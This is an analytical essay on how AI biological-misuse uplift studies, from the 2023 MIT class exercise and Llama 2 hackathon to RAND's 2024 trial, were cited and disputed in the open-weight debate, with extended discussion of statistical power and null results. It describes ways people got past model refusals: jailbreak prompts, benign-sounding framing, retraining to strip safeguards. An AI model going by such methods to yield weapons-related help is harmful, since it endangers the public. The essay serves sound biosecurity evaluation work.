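# How studies of AI misuse uplift have been cited and disputed in the debate over open-weight models

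## What an uplift study measures and what a null result can show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Since 2023, researchers have run a small number of studies of whether language models help people plan or carry out biological attacks. Supporters and critics of open-weight release often cite the same studies for opposite conclusions. Most of the studies try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Much of the dispute is about what it means when a study finds no statistically significant uplift.

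### Open weights and marginal risk

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, described what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can retrain the model on new data, and they can remove its safeguards the same way, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The developer can't recall the weights, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. People can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask. Closed models, which users reach only through a company's website or programming interface, have weaknesses too. People find prompts that get around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and some companies let customers retrain their models. But a company that hosts its own model can still watch for misuse and cut off a user.

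The usual standard for judging an open release is marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing technology, including the internet and closed models, already allows. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) built a framework on this idea. In NTIA's version, the risk has to be greater than all three of the following: the risk if the same sort of model stayed closed, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights that are already public. The standard is meant to avoid rules that treat open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another.

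An uplift study normally tests a model only against search engines, by comparing the results of people given the model with those of people given the internet. Even a large uplift doesn't show how much of that help a closed model, or an older open model that has already been widely downloaded, would also have given. Estimating the marginal risk of a particular release requires those comparisons too, and they are easy to skip.

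Most of the disputed evidence concerns biology. Governments have studied chemical and biological misuse for decades, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, describes more agreement on danger thresholds for these risks than for many other AI risks. Most leading AI companies now run their own biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026). Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, knew of no reported case of biological misuse involving AI, so researchers could only test parts of the process.

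### Three kinds of evidence

An exploratory study shows what testers can get a model to say or do, but it has no control group doing the same task without the model. The testers ask for dangerous information, get some of it, and experts judge the answers. This is good evidence that safeguards fail or that the model holds some piece of knowledge. It can't show uplift, because nobody has checked what the same people would have found in the same time with a search engine. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, often lacks the controlled structure that a causal estimate needs. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that researchers put to the model alone, have a related limit. A high score shows that the model can produce the answers, but how much of this reaches a person depends on what the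 person asks and whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

In controlled studies of information or planning, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a model, and experts then score what they write. OpenAI and RAND, a US policy research institute, published the best-known early examples in 2024. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in scores to the model rather than to, say, one group having better biologists. But the scores measure written work. Walsh objected that the RAND and OpenAI studies tested planning and access to information, not the making of a weapon. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found paper-only tasks highly dubious as stand-ins for a realistic threat.

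In a controlled wet-lab study, participants do physical laboratory work, usually with a harmless material in place of a dangerous one. Such studies can test hands-on skill, which people mostly learn by doing and which a written test can't measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot of this kind, treats the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure and recommends that researchers watch participants directly during the work. These studies take time and money, so their samples are small. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists wet-lab studies with 8 and 10 participants, compared with 100 in OpenAI's written study. The pilot paper recommends that small laboratory studies describe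 how people use the model and where they get stuck, and give less weight to significance tests. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody later cites an eight-person study as proof that a model gives no help.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly across these designs, and the results do seem to vary with the design. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes large uplift in access to information but low and uncertain uplift over the full chain of steps to an attack, so two writers can quote it accurately and report different levels of uplift.

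### How a study can miss a real effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model helps novices write a workable plan for a harmless laboratory procedure. The researcher recruits 40 novices and randomly assigns 20 to a control group with internet access only and 20 to a group with both the internet and the model. Suppose also that the model doubles the chance of success from 20% to 40%, although nobody involved can know this, and that the results match those rates exactly. Then 4 of 20 succeed in the control group, and 8 of 20 succeed with the model.

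The researcher calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference and the test's other assumptions held. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, gives 0.30. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the paper reports "no statistically significant uplift". This null result is true, even though the success rate was twice as high with the model.

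Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain the 95% confidence interval as the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, if the test's assumptions hold. For this study, the usual approximate formula gives a range from about 8 percentage points worse with the model to about 48 points better. The study therefore could not distinguish between a model that has no effect and one that more than triples the success rate.

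A small study will often miss a real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 20 people per group and true success rates of 20% and 40%, the power is about 19%, so about four out of five such studies would miss the doubling. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take roughly 90 people per group. Even then, one study in five would miss a real effect, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*.

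A null result can still be strong evidence. If a study has 500 people per group, and 100 succeed without the model and 105 with it, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse to 6 points better. If everyone had agreed beforehand that anything under 10 points was too small to matter, this study would support the claim that the model makes no meaningful difference on this task. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends fixing the smallest effect that would matter in advance, then checking whether the interval excludes it. The p-value alone can't show that an effect is too small to matter, because it is calculated by assuming there is no effect.

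Halsey cites an estimate that about half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 null results from a large project that repeated published cancer experiments. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original result nor the repeat was significant. Pawel and colleagues found that both studies had shown the effect to be negligible in only 4 cases, even under a generous definition of negligible.

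The number of null results does not settle much by itself either. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant on its own, but combining them with a standard formula gives a p-value of 0.01.

Whether a study reports a null result also depends on its cut-off for statistical significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, to guard against false alarms. It estimates that at 0.005, a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. At 0.05, the chance would be about a third. That trade-off may be sensible for a study of whether AI improves office work, but it is much less clear that a false alarm is worse than a missed effect in a study of mass-casualty weapons.

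### Four questions for any study

A study can't estimate uplift without a baseline, and the details of the baseline affect the result. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines now have AI built in and that AI writes a growing share of online content, so an "internet only" group may get some AI help even if the researchers don't want it to. Participants in that group can also cheat by using AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Both problems shrink the measured difference and so make a null result more likely.

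Whether a study could have detected an effect that matters depends on the sample size and the difficulty of the task. If nearly everyone fails with or without the model, the final success rates won't show a difference between the groups, even if the model helped a lot with the early steps. The effect that matters may also be small in absolute terms. A rise in success from 1% to 3% would be alarming for a weapon, and detecting it with 80% power would take more than 750 people in each group. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 6 of them on biology, had a median total of 110 participants.

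The task in an uplift study may not represent the real harm well. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or ask anyone to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks and, often, students. They also have to choose which pathway to test, and as one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on pathways that nobody studied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* separates lone actors, who mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment and so do more with the same information. A null result for novices working alone for a few hours is therefore weak evidence about what a group with a laboratory and a year could do.

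An uplift study estimates the effect of one model on one group of people at one time, so its result may not apply to the open model at issue. If the tested model kept its safeguards and refused some requests, the result may understate what people could get from an open model of similar ability with the safeguards removed. A study of a leading closed model may overstate what open models could do at the time, though perhaps not for long, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year. People also get better at using these systems, so repeating an old study with the same model could give a different result.

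Strength on one of these questions doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, a large, well-run trial that tests the wrong task measures uplift precisely, but only for that task.

### Selective citation and the burden of proof

Selective citation means citing only the studies, or the parts of a study, that favour one conclusion. In the 40-person example, a company that wants to publish its weights could report "no significant uplift" and leave out the confidence interval, while a campaigner for restrictions could report that the model doubled the success rate and leave out the p-value of 0.30.

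Some of the disagreement is over who has to prove what, and which mistake would be worse. Two careful readers can accept the whole result, from 8 points worse to 48 points better, and still disagree about what should follow. One thinks that governments shouldn't restrict the publication of useful software until someone has shown that it adds risk, and the study hasn't shown that. The other thinks that a developer should show that an irreversible step is safe before taking it, and the study hasn't shown that either. A better significance test won't settle this. Both readers can cite NTIA's report, which warns against undue strictness towards open models but also warns that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the models are out.

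McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether a test could "rule in" a dangerous capability, "rule out" one, or do both. The distinction is useful here because readers who want proof of risk need a different test from readers who want proof of safety. A small study that finds a large and clear uplift can help to rule a danger in, but if it finds no uplift, it rules out very little. After such a null result, a reader who wants proof of risk can fairly say that the proof is still missing, but not that the study showed the model to be safe.

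How a writer treats results that contradict their position can help show whether they hold a principled view of the burden of proof or are citing selectively. Someone who dismisses an alarming demonstration because it had no control group, then offers an underpowered null result as proof of safety, has applied different standards to the two studies.

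## 2023: Alarming studies without a control group, and the case against them

In 2023, two studies by overlapping teams reported that chatbots had given people much of the information they would need to obtain a pandemic virus. Neither study had a control group working from the internet alone. Policy papers cited the first study as evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier. That November, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, traced one policy paper's citations back to their sources. Several of the researchers involved replied in the comments, and both sides conceded some points.

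### A one-hour class exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise from a course at MIT. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level science training did not take part. Each group had an hour to get chatbots to guide it through choosing, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The groups could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, but students could use search engines on their own devices.

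The chatbots named four potential pandemic viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested ways to work around a lack of skill. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreak prompts that were easy to find online. The third group wrote as though it were worried about laboratory accidents and got no refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, "as soon as they are credibly identified". That last condition makes this largely a warning about a future in which somebody identifies a more dangerous virus. They didn't think any of the four viruses was an especially likely route to a deliberate pandemic, which was partly why they thought it safe to publish. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing one. They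 attributed this mostly to gaps in public knowledge about viruses, and less to the limits of the chatbots.

The exercise had no scoring. At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found, and the paper was based on those reports. The methods section describes it as a qualitative classroom exercise without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records.

A control group of the same size would still have left the study too small to show a statistically significant difference. The most lopsided result possible would have been for all three chatbot groups to succeed and three groups using only search engines to fail. Fisher's exact test would give that result a p-value of 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

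The exercise wasn't a study of open weights either, and the best-known model in it, GPT-4, was closed. Soice and colleagues recommended outside evaluation of new models larger than GPT-3 before public release, better screening of DNA orders, and the removal of the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimated that the last measure would affect under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. That measure bears most directly on open models, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had.

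### The Llama 2 hackathon

The second study was about open weights. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) ran a hackathon with 17 participants, who had college to graduate-level knowledge of biology. Participants were told to pretend to be malicious, to make that intent as plain as possible, and to work out whether they could obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. They typed their questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, side by side. The "Base" version had its safeguards in place. The researchers had retrained the "Spicy" version to remove its safeguards, and had also trained it on virology papers. Participants could search the web for material that the chatbots suggested but couldn't supply.

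The researchers privately used public sources to map several routes to the virus and list the key information for each step. They then scored the participants' chat logs against this list. The Base model usually refused. The Spicy model gave some participants nearly all the key information, though nobody got all of it. The team withheld the detailed logs as hazardous and offered to consider requests for an expanded set case by case.

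A checklist is better than a verbal report at the end of a class, but the same team wrote the checklist and marked the logs. Participants got marks for information that appeared in their logs, whether or not they understood it or could tell it from the model's mistakes. The checklist also came from public sources, so experts could evidently find everything on it without Llama 2. Nobody tested how much of it these 17 people could have found with a search engine.

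The hackathon did include one real comparison, between the Base model and Spicy, the version with its safeguards removed. It shows that removing the safeguards changes the answers a user gets after announcing a plan for mass murder, but few attackers would announce one. The third group in the MIT class got everything it asked for from safeguarded chatbots by sounding responsible, so the gap between Base and Spicy probably overstates what a careful user would gain from the removal. This matters because the case against open weights depends on open models giving help that closed ones would withhold.

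Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which uncontrolled access does more harm than good, but their main conclusion was that future models would. They predicted that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They proposed liability rules based on those for nuclear power. Developers who released weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for damage above a catastrophic threshold, whoever caused it, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for good safety tests, and a model with no dangerous biological ability would cost less to insure.

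### How the first study travelled

Other people's descriptions of the MIT exercise made its finding sound more certain. The Decoder's news article *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* attributed the claim in its headline to the study, although nobody in the study had created anything. The article also credited the work to Cambridge and Harvard Universities, apparently confusing Cambridge University in England with Cambridge, Massachusetts, where MIT is.

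The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cited the study in its overview of catastrophic AI risks. In the passage that 1a3orn quotes, it wrote that AIs like ChatGPT can provide step-by-step instructions for creating the deadliest known pathogens while evading safety protocols. The study doesn't support the claim about step-by-step instructions. Soice and colleagues wrote that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a laboratory protocol, and that the chatbots had pointed them to instructions others had already published. The study didn't test whether ChatGPT adds anything to those instructions.

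Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) cited the exercise more carefully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They cited the exercise twice, first when writing that foundation models "may" reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research, and again when writing that the models too risky to release may include any that can materially assist the development of biological weapons. Both sentences are hedged, and the second only describes a kind of model that might exist. Still, a reader who sees the citations will probably assume that someone has measured the effect.

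In both places, the MIT exercise is cited alongside *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink 2023), an overview of ways in which language models might lower the barriers to misuse. The paper contains no experiments, and as 1a3orn points out, one of its four arguments about language models is little more than a mention of the MIT exercise. It also leaves open how much better such models are than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. The two citations therefore look like two separate pieces of evidence, although Sandbrink's paper relies partly on the MIT exercise.

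After 2023, the forum post *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* still listed the exercise among evaluations finding that AI help can improve attempts to plan an attack, "at least to some extent". The exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show that AI help improved those attempts.

### 1a3orn's two tests

1a3orn proposed two tests for any argument that open models add to biological risk. One, the substitution test, applies the marginal risk standard to information. It requires evidence that models can or will provide information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. If an encyclopedia explains how to make gunpowder, there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining it.

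Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They wrote that they weren't claiming the information was otherwise unattainable, only that a model can act as a tutor and help people judge quickly what is feasible. That is a fair answer to the strictest version of the test, since uplift includes doing the same thing faster or with less skill, but it doesn't address the milder version, in which a model adds little if the alternative is only slightly less convenient. Neither study passes that version, because neither included an internet-only group to measure how much less convenient the alternative was.

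1a3orn then made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. After a handful of Google searches, 1a3orn concluded that most of the alarming material from the MIT exercise is extremely easy to find, even for a non-expert. But 1a3orn had just read the paper and knew what to search for, which the students did not when they started, so these searches can't stand in for the control group the exercise lacked.

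The blocker test requires evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. For atomic bombs the main obstacle is probably refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn argued that if 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in something other than knowledge, a model can remove at most the remaining 0.1%.

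This test seems right, and neither study met it experimentally, since neither involved laboratory work. But the arithmetic is too simple, because it assumes a person who faces every obstacle at once. A group that has a laboratory and skilled staff but lacks one piece of knowledge could gain a great deal from a model, even if knowledge were a tiny share of the total effort. One commenter with a degree in molecular biology thought that people who already have training and equipment were the greater worry, but added that they know how to search the scientific literature.

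### Where the citations ended

1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues that looked relevant. Some were background. In one cited study, chemists had given GPT-4 a set of 17 specialist tools, and 1a3orn argued that anyone able to build such a system probably didn't need the model's help. Other citations led to documents from AI companies. Seger and colleagues had cited OpenAI for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but the passage 1a3orn found was about compounds that were publicly available online, which is weak evidence that the model offers any advantage over the internet.

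Of all the cited sources, Anthropic came closest to a finding of uplift. It had worked with biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and it concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious user's work compared with internet access alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but expected serious risks within two to three years. But Anthropic didn't publish the data behind this judgement, and 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours trying to find the same things online. Seger and colleagues quoted the "likely small today" in one passage, but in another they reported only that testing of Claude 2 had found "significant potential for biosecurity risks".

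That left the two scientific papers, so apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, the citations led back only to one uncontrolled class exercise. The finding holds for this paper. 1a3orn argued that it applied to the whole field because many policy experts had praised the paper, but a commenter noticed that all four experts linked as evidence were its co-authors. One of them replied that they had only said they were pleased to have contributed. The same co-author agreed that the criticisms of the biology citations and of how strongly the paper had put its case were valid.

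1a3orn also claimed that nothing in this chain, apart from Anthropic's work, could have led to the conclusion that open models were fine. That claim is too strong, because if the chatbots in the MIT class had refused every request or invented all their answers, this would have been evidence that they gave novices little help. An exploratory study can therefore provide evidence against the danger, even though it can't show uplift.

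### The change between versions, and the money

1a3orn and others criticized the first version of the hackathon paper for lacking a search-engine comparison. They also objected that the team had trained the Spicy model on openly available virology papers and then blamed the model for what it had learned from them. On 1 November 2023, Gopal and colleagues posted a second version, adding that the virology training had taught the model nothing useful and that the model behaved much like a version with only its safeguards removed.

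If that is true, it strengthens the study, because anyone can remove safeguards cheaply and no special training would be needed. But the team reported no experiment comparing the two models, and 1a3orn was right to object that a claim added in answer to a criticism needs data. 1a3orn also concluded, optimistically, that if training on virology papers doesn't work, developers can leave biology out of an open model and nobody will be able to put it back. One small team's failed attempt doesn't show that. It is another null result, and the team didn't report how hard it tried.

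The harshest charge was about funding. 1a3orn traced funding for much of the citation network to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. By the essay's figures, the foundation had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity group where two of the MIT paper's authors worked. It had also given $77,000 to Sandbrink, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The hackathon paper also acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. 1a3orn suggested that either the foundation had paid for honest research that happened to lack control groups, or it had wanted papers to cite in support of a policy it already favoured.

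A commenter who had worked for 18 months at another organisation with the same funder said that the foundation let its grantees choose their research topics, with one exception they could recall. They also pointed out that it had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, home to a researcher 1a3orn had cited for the view that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. Another commenter blamed a habit of deferring to colleagues' headline results without checking them. 1a3orn later made the post's ending more tentative and accepted that an explanation involving less intent was reasonable.

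The shared funding is a good reason to read the papers closely, and perhaps a reason not to count them as independent. But it doesn't strengthen the case against the experiments. They lacked a control group regardless of who funded them, and the same funding wouldn't make a well-controlled study any worse.

### What each side conceded

One of the hackathon's authors replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, speaking only for themselves. They wrote that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one, the claim that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts "does not follow from the paper". The team had discussed including a control but decided against it, and the author did not explain why. The author also thought it not unreasonable to say that the team could have made its argument about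 future models without running the hackathon, but believed the demonstration made the point clearer to a policy audience.

That last admission is awkward. A demonstration that persuades policymakers without bearing on the conclusion is close to what 1a3orn had complained about.

Other commenters objected that the essay had misdescribed its main target, a paper by Seger and colleagues, which it introduces as an argument for banning powerful open models. In fact, Seger and colleagues asked for risk assessments, alternatives to open release and government oversight where the stakes were high. They defined a "highly capable" model as one that often matches or beats humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. They said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky, or making any predictions about the next generation.

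1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought Seger and colleagues' paper blurred it too. Many pages before the footnote, they write that it is "prudent to assume" the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. 1a3orn argued that if the footnote is taken literally, the only advice left is not to release a model when the risks outweigh the benefits, which nobody disputes.

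The two passages are compatible, since people can recommend precautions against a harm without predicting it. But on that reading, the recommendations rest on the speed of AI progress and the fact that nobody can take back a release. Seger and colleagues could have made the same recommendations without the two biology citations. This weakens the paper's evidence, but it also means that discrediting the MIT exercise does little damage to the paper's argument.

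The confusion extended beyond one paper. A commenter on the essay complained that the open-source community kept attacking a claim about current models that "nobody serious" was making. Another replied that one of the hackathon's authors had seemed to say that same week that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. Supporters of open release therefore had some reason to be unsure which models their opponents meant. One supporter thought it quite possible that open models more capable than GPT-4 would be banned within two years, but no such ban followed.

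A commenter pointed out that Gopal and colleagues had not asked for a ban. 1a3orn replied that the compulsory catastrophe insurance they proposed would amount to one, and that the same rule in 1995 would have prevented nearly all open-source software. That comparison is doubtful, because premiums under the proposal would depend on dangerous abilities that most software doesn't have. But Gopal and colleagues had also written that avoiding the spread of weights was the only way to prevent mass harm from misused AI, so it was reasonable to suspect they wouldn't have minded prohibitive premiums.

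### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A SecureBio employee offered a different defence in the comments on the essay. The employee said that people who work on biological risk often hold evidence they believe would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic route for a non-expert to a particular virus, and that this helps explain their confidence. The employee also acknowledged that if someone has misread a secret example, outsiders cannot correct the mistake.

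1a3orn agreed that the problem was real and unfortunate, but thought it put more of a burden on the researchers. In 1a3orn's view, a group that wants new laws based on secret information should make sure the reasoning it does publish is beyond reproach. It should state what evidence would prove it wrong, and invite trusted opponents to examine its work and pay them for their time. The employee liked the proposal, but answered that laws on spying and nuclear secrets already rest on information the public can't see.

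Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the hackathon's chat logs and checklist, but it can't explain the missing control group. The team could have given the same task to people with search engines and published each group's average score without revealing any item on the checklist. The paper's own author in effect acknowledged this, saying the team might still be able to run a control group afterwards because the paper had left out most of the details of the route.

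### Does a missing control group refute a claim about future models?

The hackathon's results are consistent with anything from no help to a great deal of help, so they provide little evidence for or against the claim about future models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues later graded the study against their marginal risk framework, but a low grade for a study is not evidence that the danger is absent either.

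The claim therefore depends on its other evidence, which is of uneven quality. The hackathon showed that people can remove a model's safeguards. The idea that future models would be better tutors and make fewer mistakes was a forecast, though a reasonable one. In the comments on the essay, the hackathon's author challenged sceptics to bet that language models would have roughly no effect on drug research or general biology in the next three to ten years. The author argued that anyone who refused the bet should explain why weapons research would be different. A commenter who favoured open source agreed that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument in the long run, but added that paper and electric light are useful for making them too.

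1a3orn's best reply was that closed models would provide much of the same help. The author's examples of what a tutor could offer were answers to ordinary laboratory questions that a new student might ask, and a closed model would answer those for anyone. If most of the useful questions sound innocent, then most of the help is available whether or not anyone releases weights, and the marginal risk of an open release is smaller than the total risk from AI. The author suggested identity checks and better safeguards for closed models, which would widen the gap between open and closed models again, but in 2023 those were mostly proposals.

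The weakest part of the argument was the assumption that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Better models would not make this assumption true, and no experiment on written answers could test it.

1a3orn also rewrote a passage from the hackathon paper, replacing "LLMs" with "Google search", to show that the same words would have justified banning search engines. The passage is open to this parody because it gives no idea of how large the effect would be, but the parody doesn't show that the effect is small. Search engines may well have helped a few dangerous people, and societies accepted that because the benefits were enormous.

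The claim was also untestable as Gopal and colleagues stated it, because "future models" specifies no date or level of ability. Even a perfect controlled study that found no uplift from Llama 2, or from the next model, wouldn't have contradicted it. To test the claim, researchers would have had to name a task and a level of performance in advance, then run the same comparison on each new generation of models.

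Some readers thought the evidence already justified action. One commenter on the essay argued for temporary regulation while researchers ran better tests. 1a3orn doubted that the rules would be temporary, and the commenter agreed, because they were fairly sure the better tests would confirm the danger. The hackathon's author was less certain, and hoped that more rigorous studies, including a controlled one then under way at RAND, would make the risks "(or lack thereof)" clearer in the coming months.

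## January to March 2024: RAND and OpenAI find no significant uplift

On 25 January 2024, RAND published the controlled study that the hackathon's author had been waiting for, and OpenAI published a similar one on 31 January. Both had the internet-only control group that the 2023 studies lacked. Neither found a statistically significant difference between groups in its main results. Headlines and some of RAND's own publicity soon presented this as a finding that models gave no help, but neither study was large enough to show that.

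### RAND's twelve teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked researchers to play the part of attackers and write a plan. The main experiment had 12 teams of three people and four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Of the three teams on each scenario, one had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labeled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. Mouton and colleagues did not name the models, both from summer 2023, because they didn't want readers to draw conclusions about particular products. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

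Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, marked each plan for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional marks, met for two days to debate them, and then marked again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two marks and took the square root to get a "viability" score, which penalises plans with uneven marks. A plan with a 5 and a 1 scores 2.2, compared with 3 for a plan with two 3s.

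| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points below them, and neither difference was significant. No plan came near the "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7.

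Each score in the table comes from a single team, so one unusual team can change the result a lot. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected it had underperformed. Without scenario 4, the teams with models would have been about 0.57 points behind instead of 0.22.

### The range of effects that fit RAND's data

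Mouton and colleagues reported a t-value of -0.49, which can be used to calculate a confidence interval. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance if the study were repeated. Dividing the observed difference of -0.22 by -0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45, or 0.46 using the unrounded averages in the table. For a 95% interval with so few teams, the standard error is multiplied by about 2.25, which gives a margin of about 1.03 points either side of the observed difference. The interval runs from about 1.25 points worse with a model to 0.80 points better.

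This calculation assumes that the 12 scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped within each group. It allows the two groups to have different spreads, and it reproduces RAND's t-value and p-value. It does not adjust for differences in difficulty between scenarios. Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario gives a slightly wider interval, from about 1.4 points worse to 1.0 better.

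An improvement of 0.80 points would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3. On the experts' scale, a 3 has significant flaws and needs substantial revision, while a 4 has multiple flaws and needs more work. The study is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect, at least for these models and teams, because 12 teams would probably have been enough to detect it if the models had turned the average bad plan into a good one. But the study can't distinguish between a model that does nothing and one that makes a poor plan somewhat less poor. For LLM A alone, the interval is much wider, from about 1.8 points worse to 2.0 better.

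Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their sample size, writing that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 points and that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Both figures are a little optimistic. If a model improved plans by 1.0 points, a study like this would have only about an even chance of finding a significant result. The true improvement would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have the usual 80% power. With a sample ten times larger, the smallest difference that could reach significance would be about 0.3, which is still above 0.22.

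### What the summaries of RAND dropped

LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said in interviews that they had gone back to ordinary searching. One team found it hard to use "even as a research assistant" because it blocked work on the biology and much of the operational planning. Mouton and colleagues thought these refusals probably explained why LLM A's teams scored about the same as the teams without a model. If so, the study was partly comparing two groups that both relied on ordinary internet searches.

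Teams using LLM B got around its safeguards more easily, and two of them were pleased with it, though one of those two received the lowest score of the 12. Other users of LLM B complained that its answers were inconsistent and that checking them took up the time it saved. Mouton and colleagues could not establish why LLM B's teams did worse, or whether they really did, given the sample size.

Three more teams took part outside the main comparison, all working on scenario 3 with a model. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all 15 teams. Much of the debate is about whether models let novices do what only experts could do before, but these scores don't show whether the model helped, because RAND had no team of similar novices working with the internet alone. The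 novices might have scored even lower without a model, or the model might have misled them.

Mouton and colleagues added the last team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, after seeing the other teams struggle to get useful help. Using LLM B, it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. In the same scenario, the main team using LLM B had scored 3.24 and the internet-only team 3.57.

RAND explained the team's top mark by how its plan was scored and by the team's own research, rather than by a dangerous capability that the refusals had been hiding. The team started and finished later than the others, only four experts marked its plan, and the plan didn't go through the formal discussion. After that discussion, the other plans' marks had fallen by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would put the team's plan at about 4.7, in second place. After reading the chat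 logs and talking to the team, RAND attributed its good biology mark to diligent reading of the scientific literature, and said the team hadn't relied on the model for the main ideas of its operational plan either.

RAND's account may well be right, since it had the logs. But it explains one team's result after the fact, and there was no team of jailbreakers without a model to compare it with. Mouton and colleagues concluded more cautiously from the extra teams that a team's membership seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. This is also a reason 12 teams were too few, since such large differences between teams would hide a modest effect of the model.

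### How far RAND's own conclusion went

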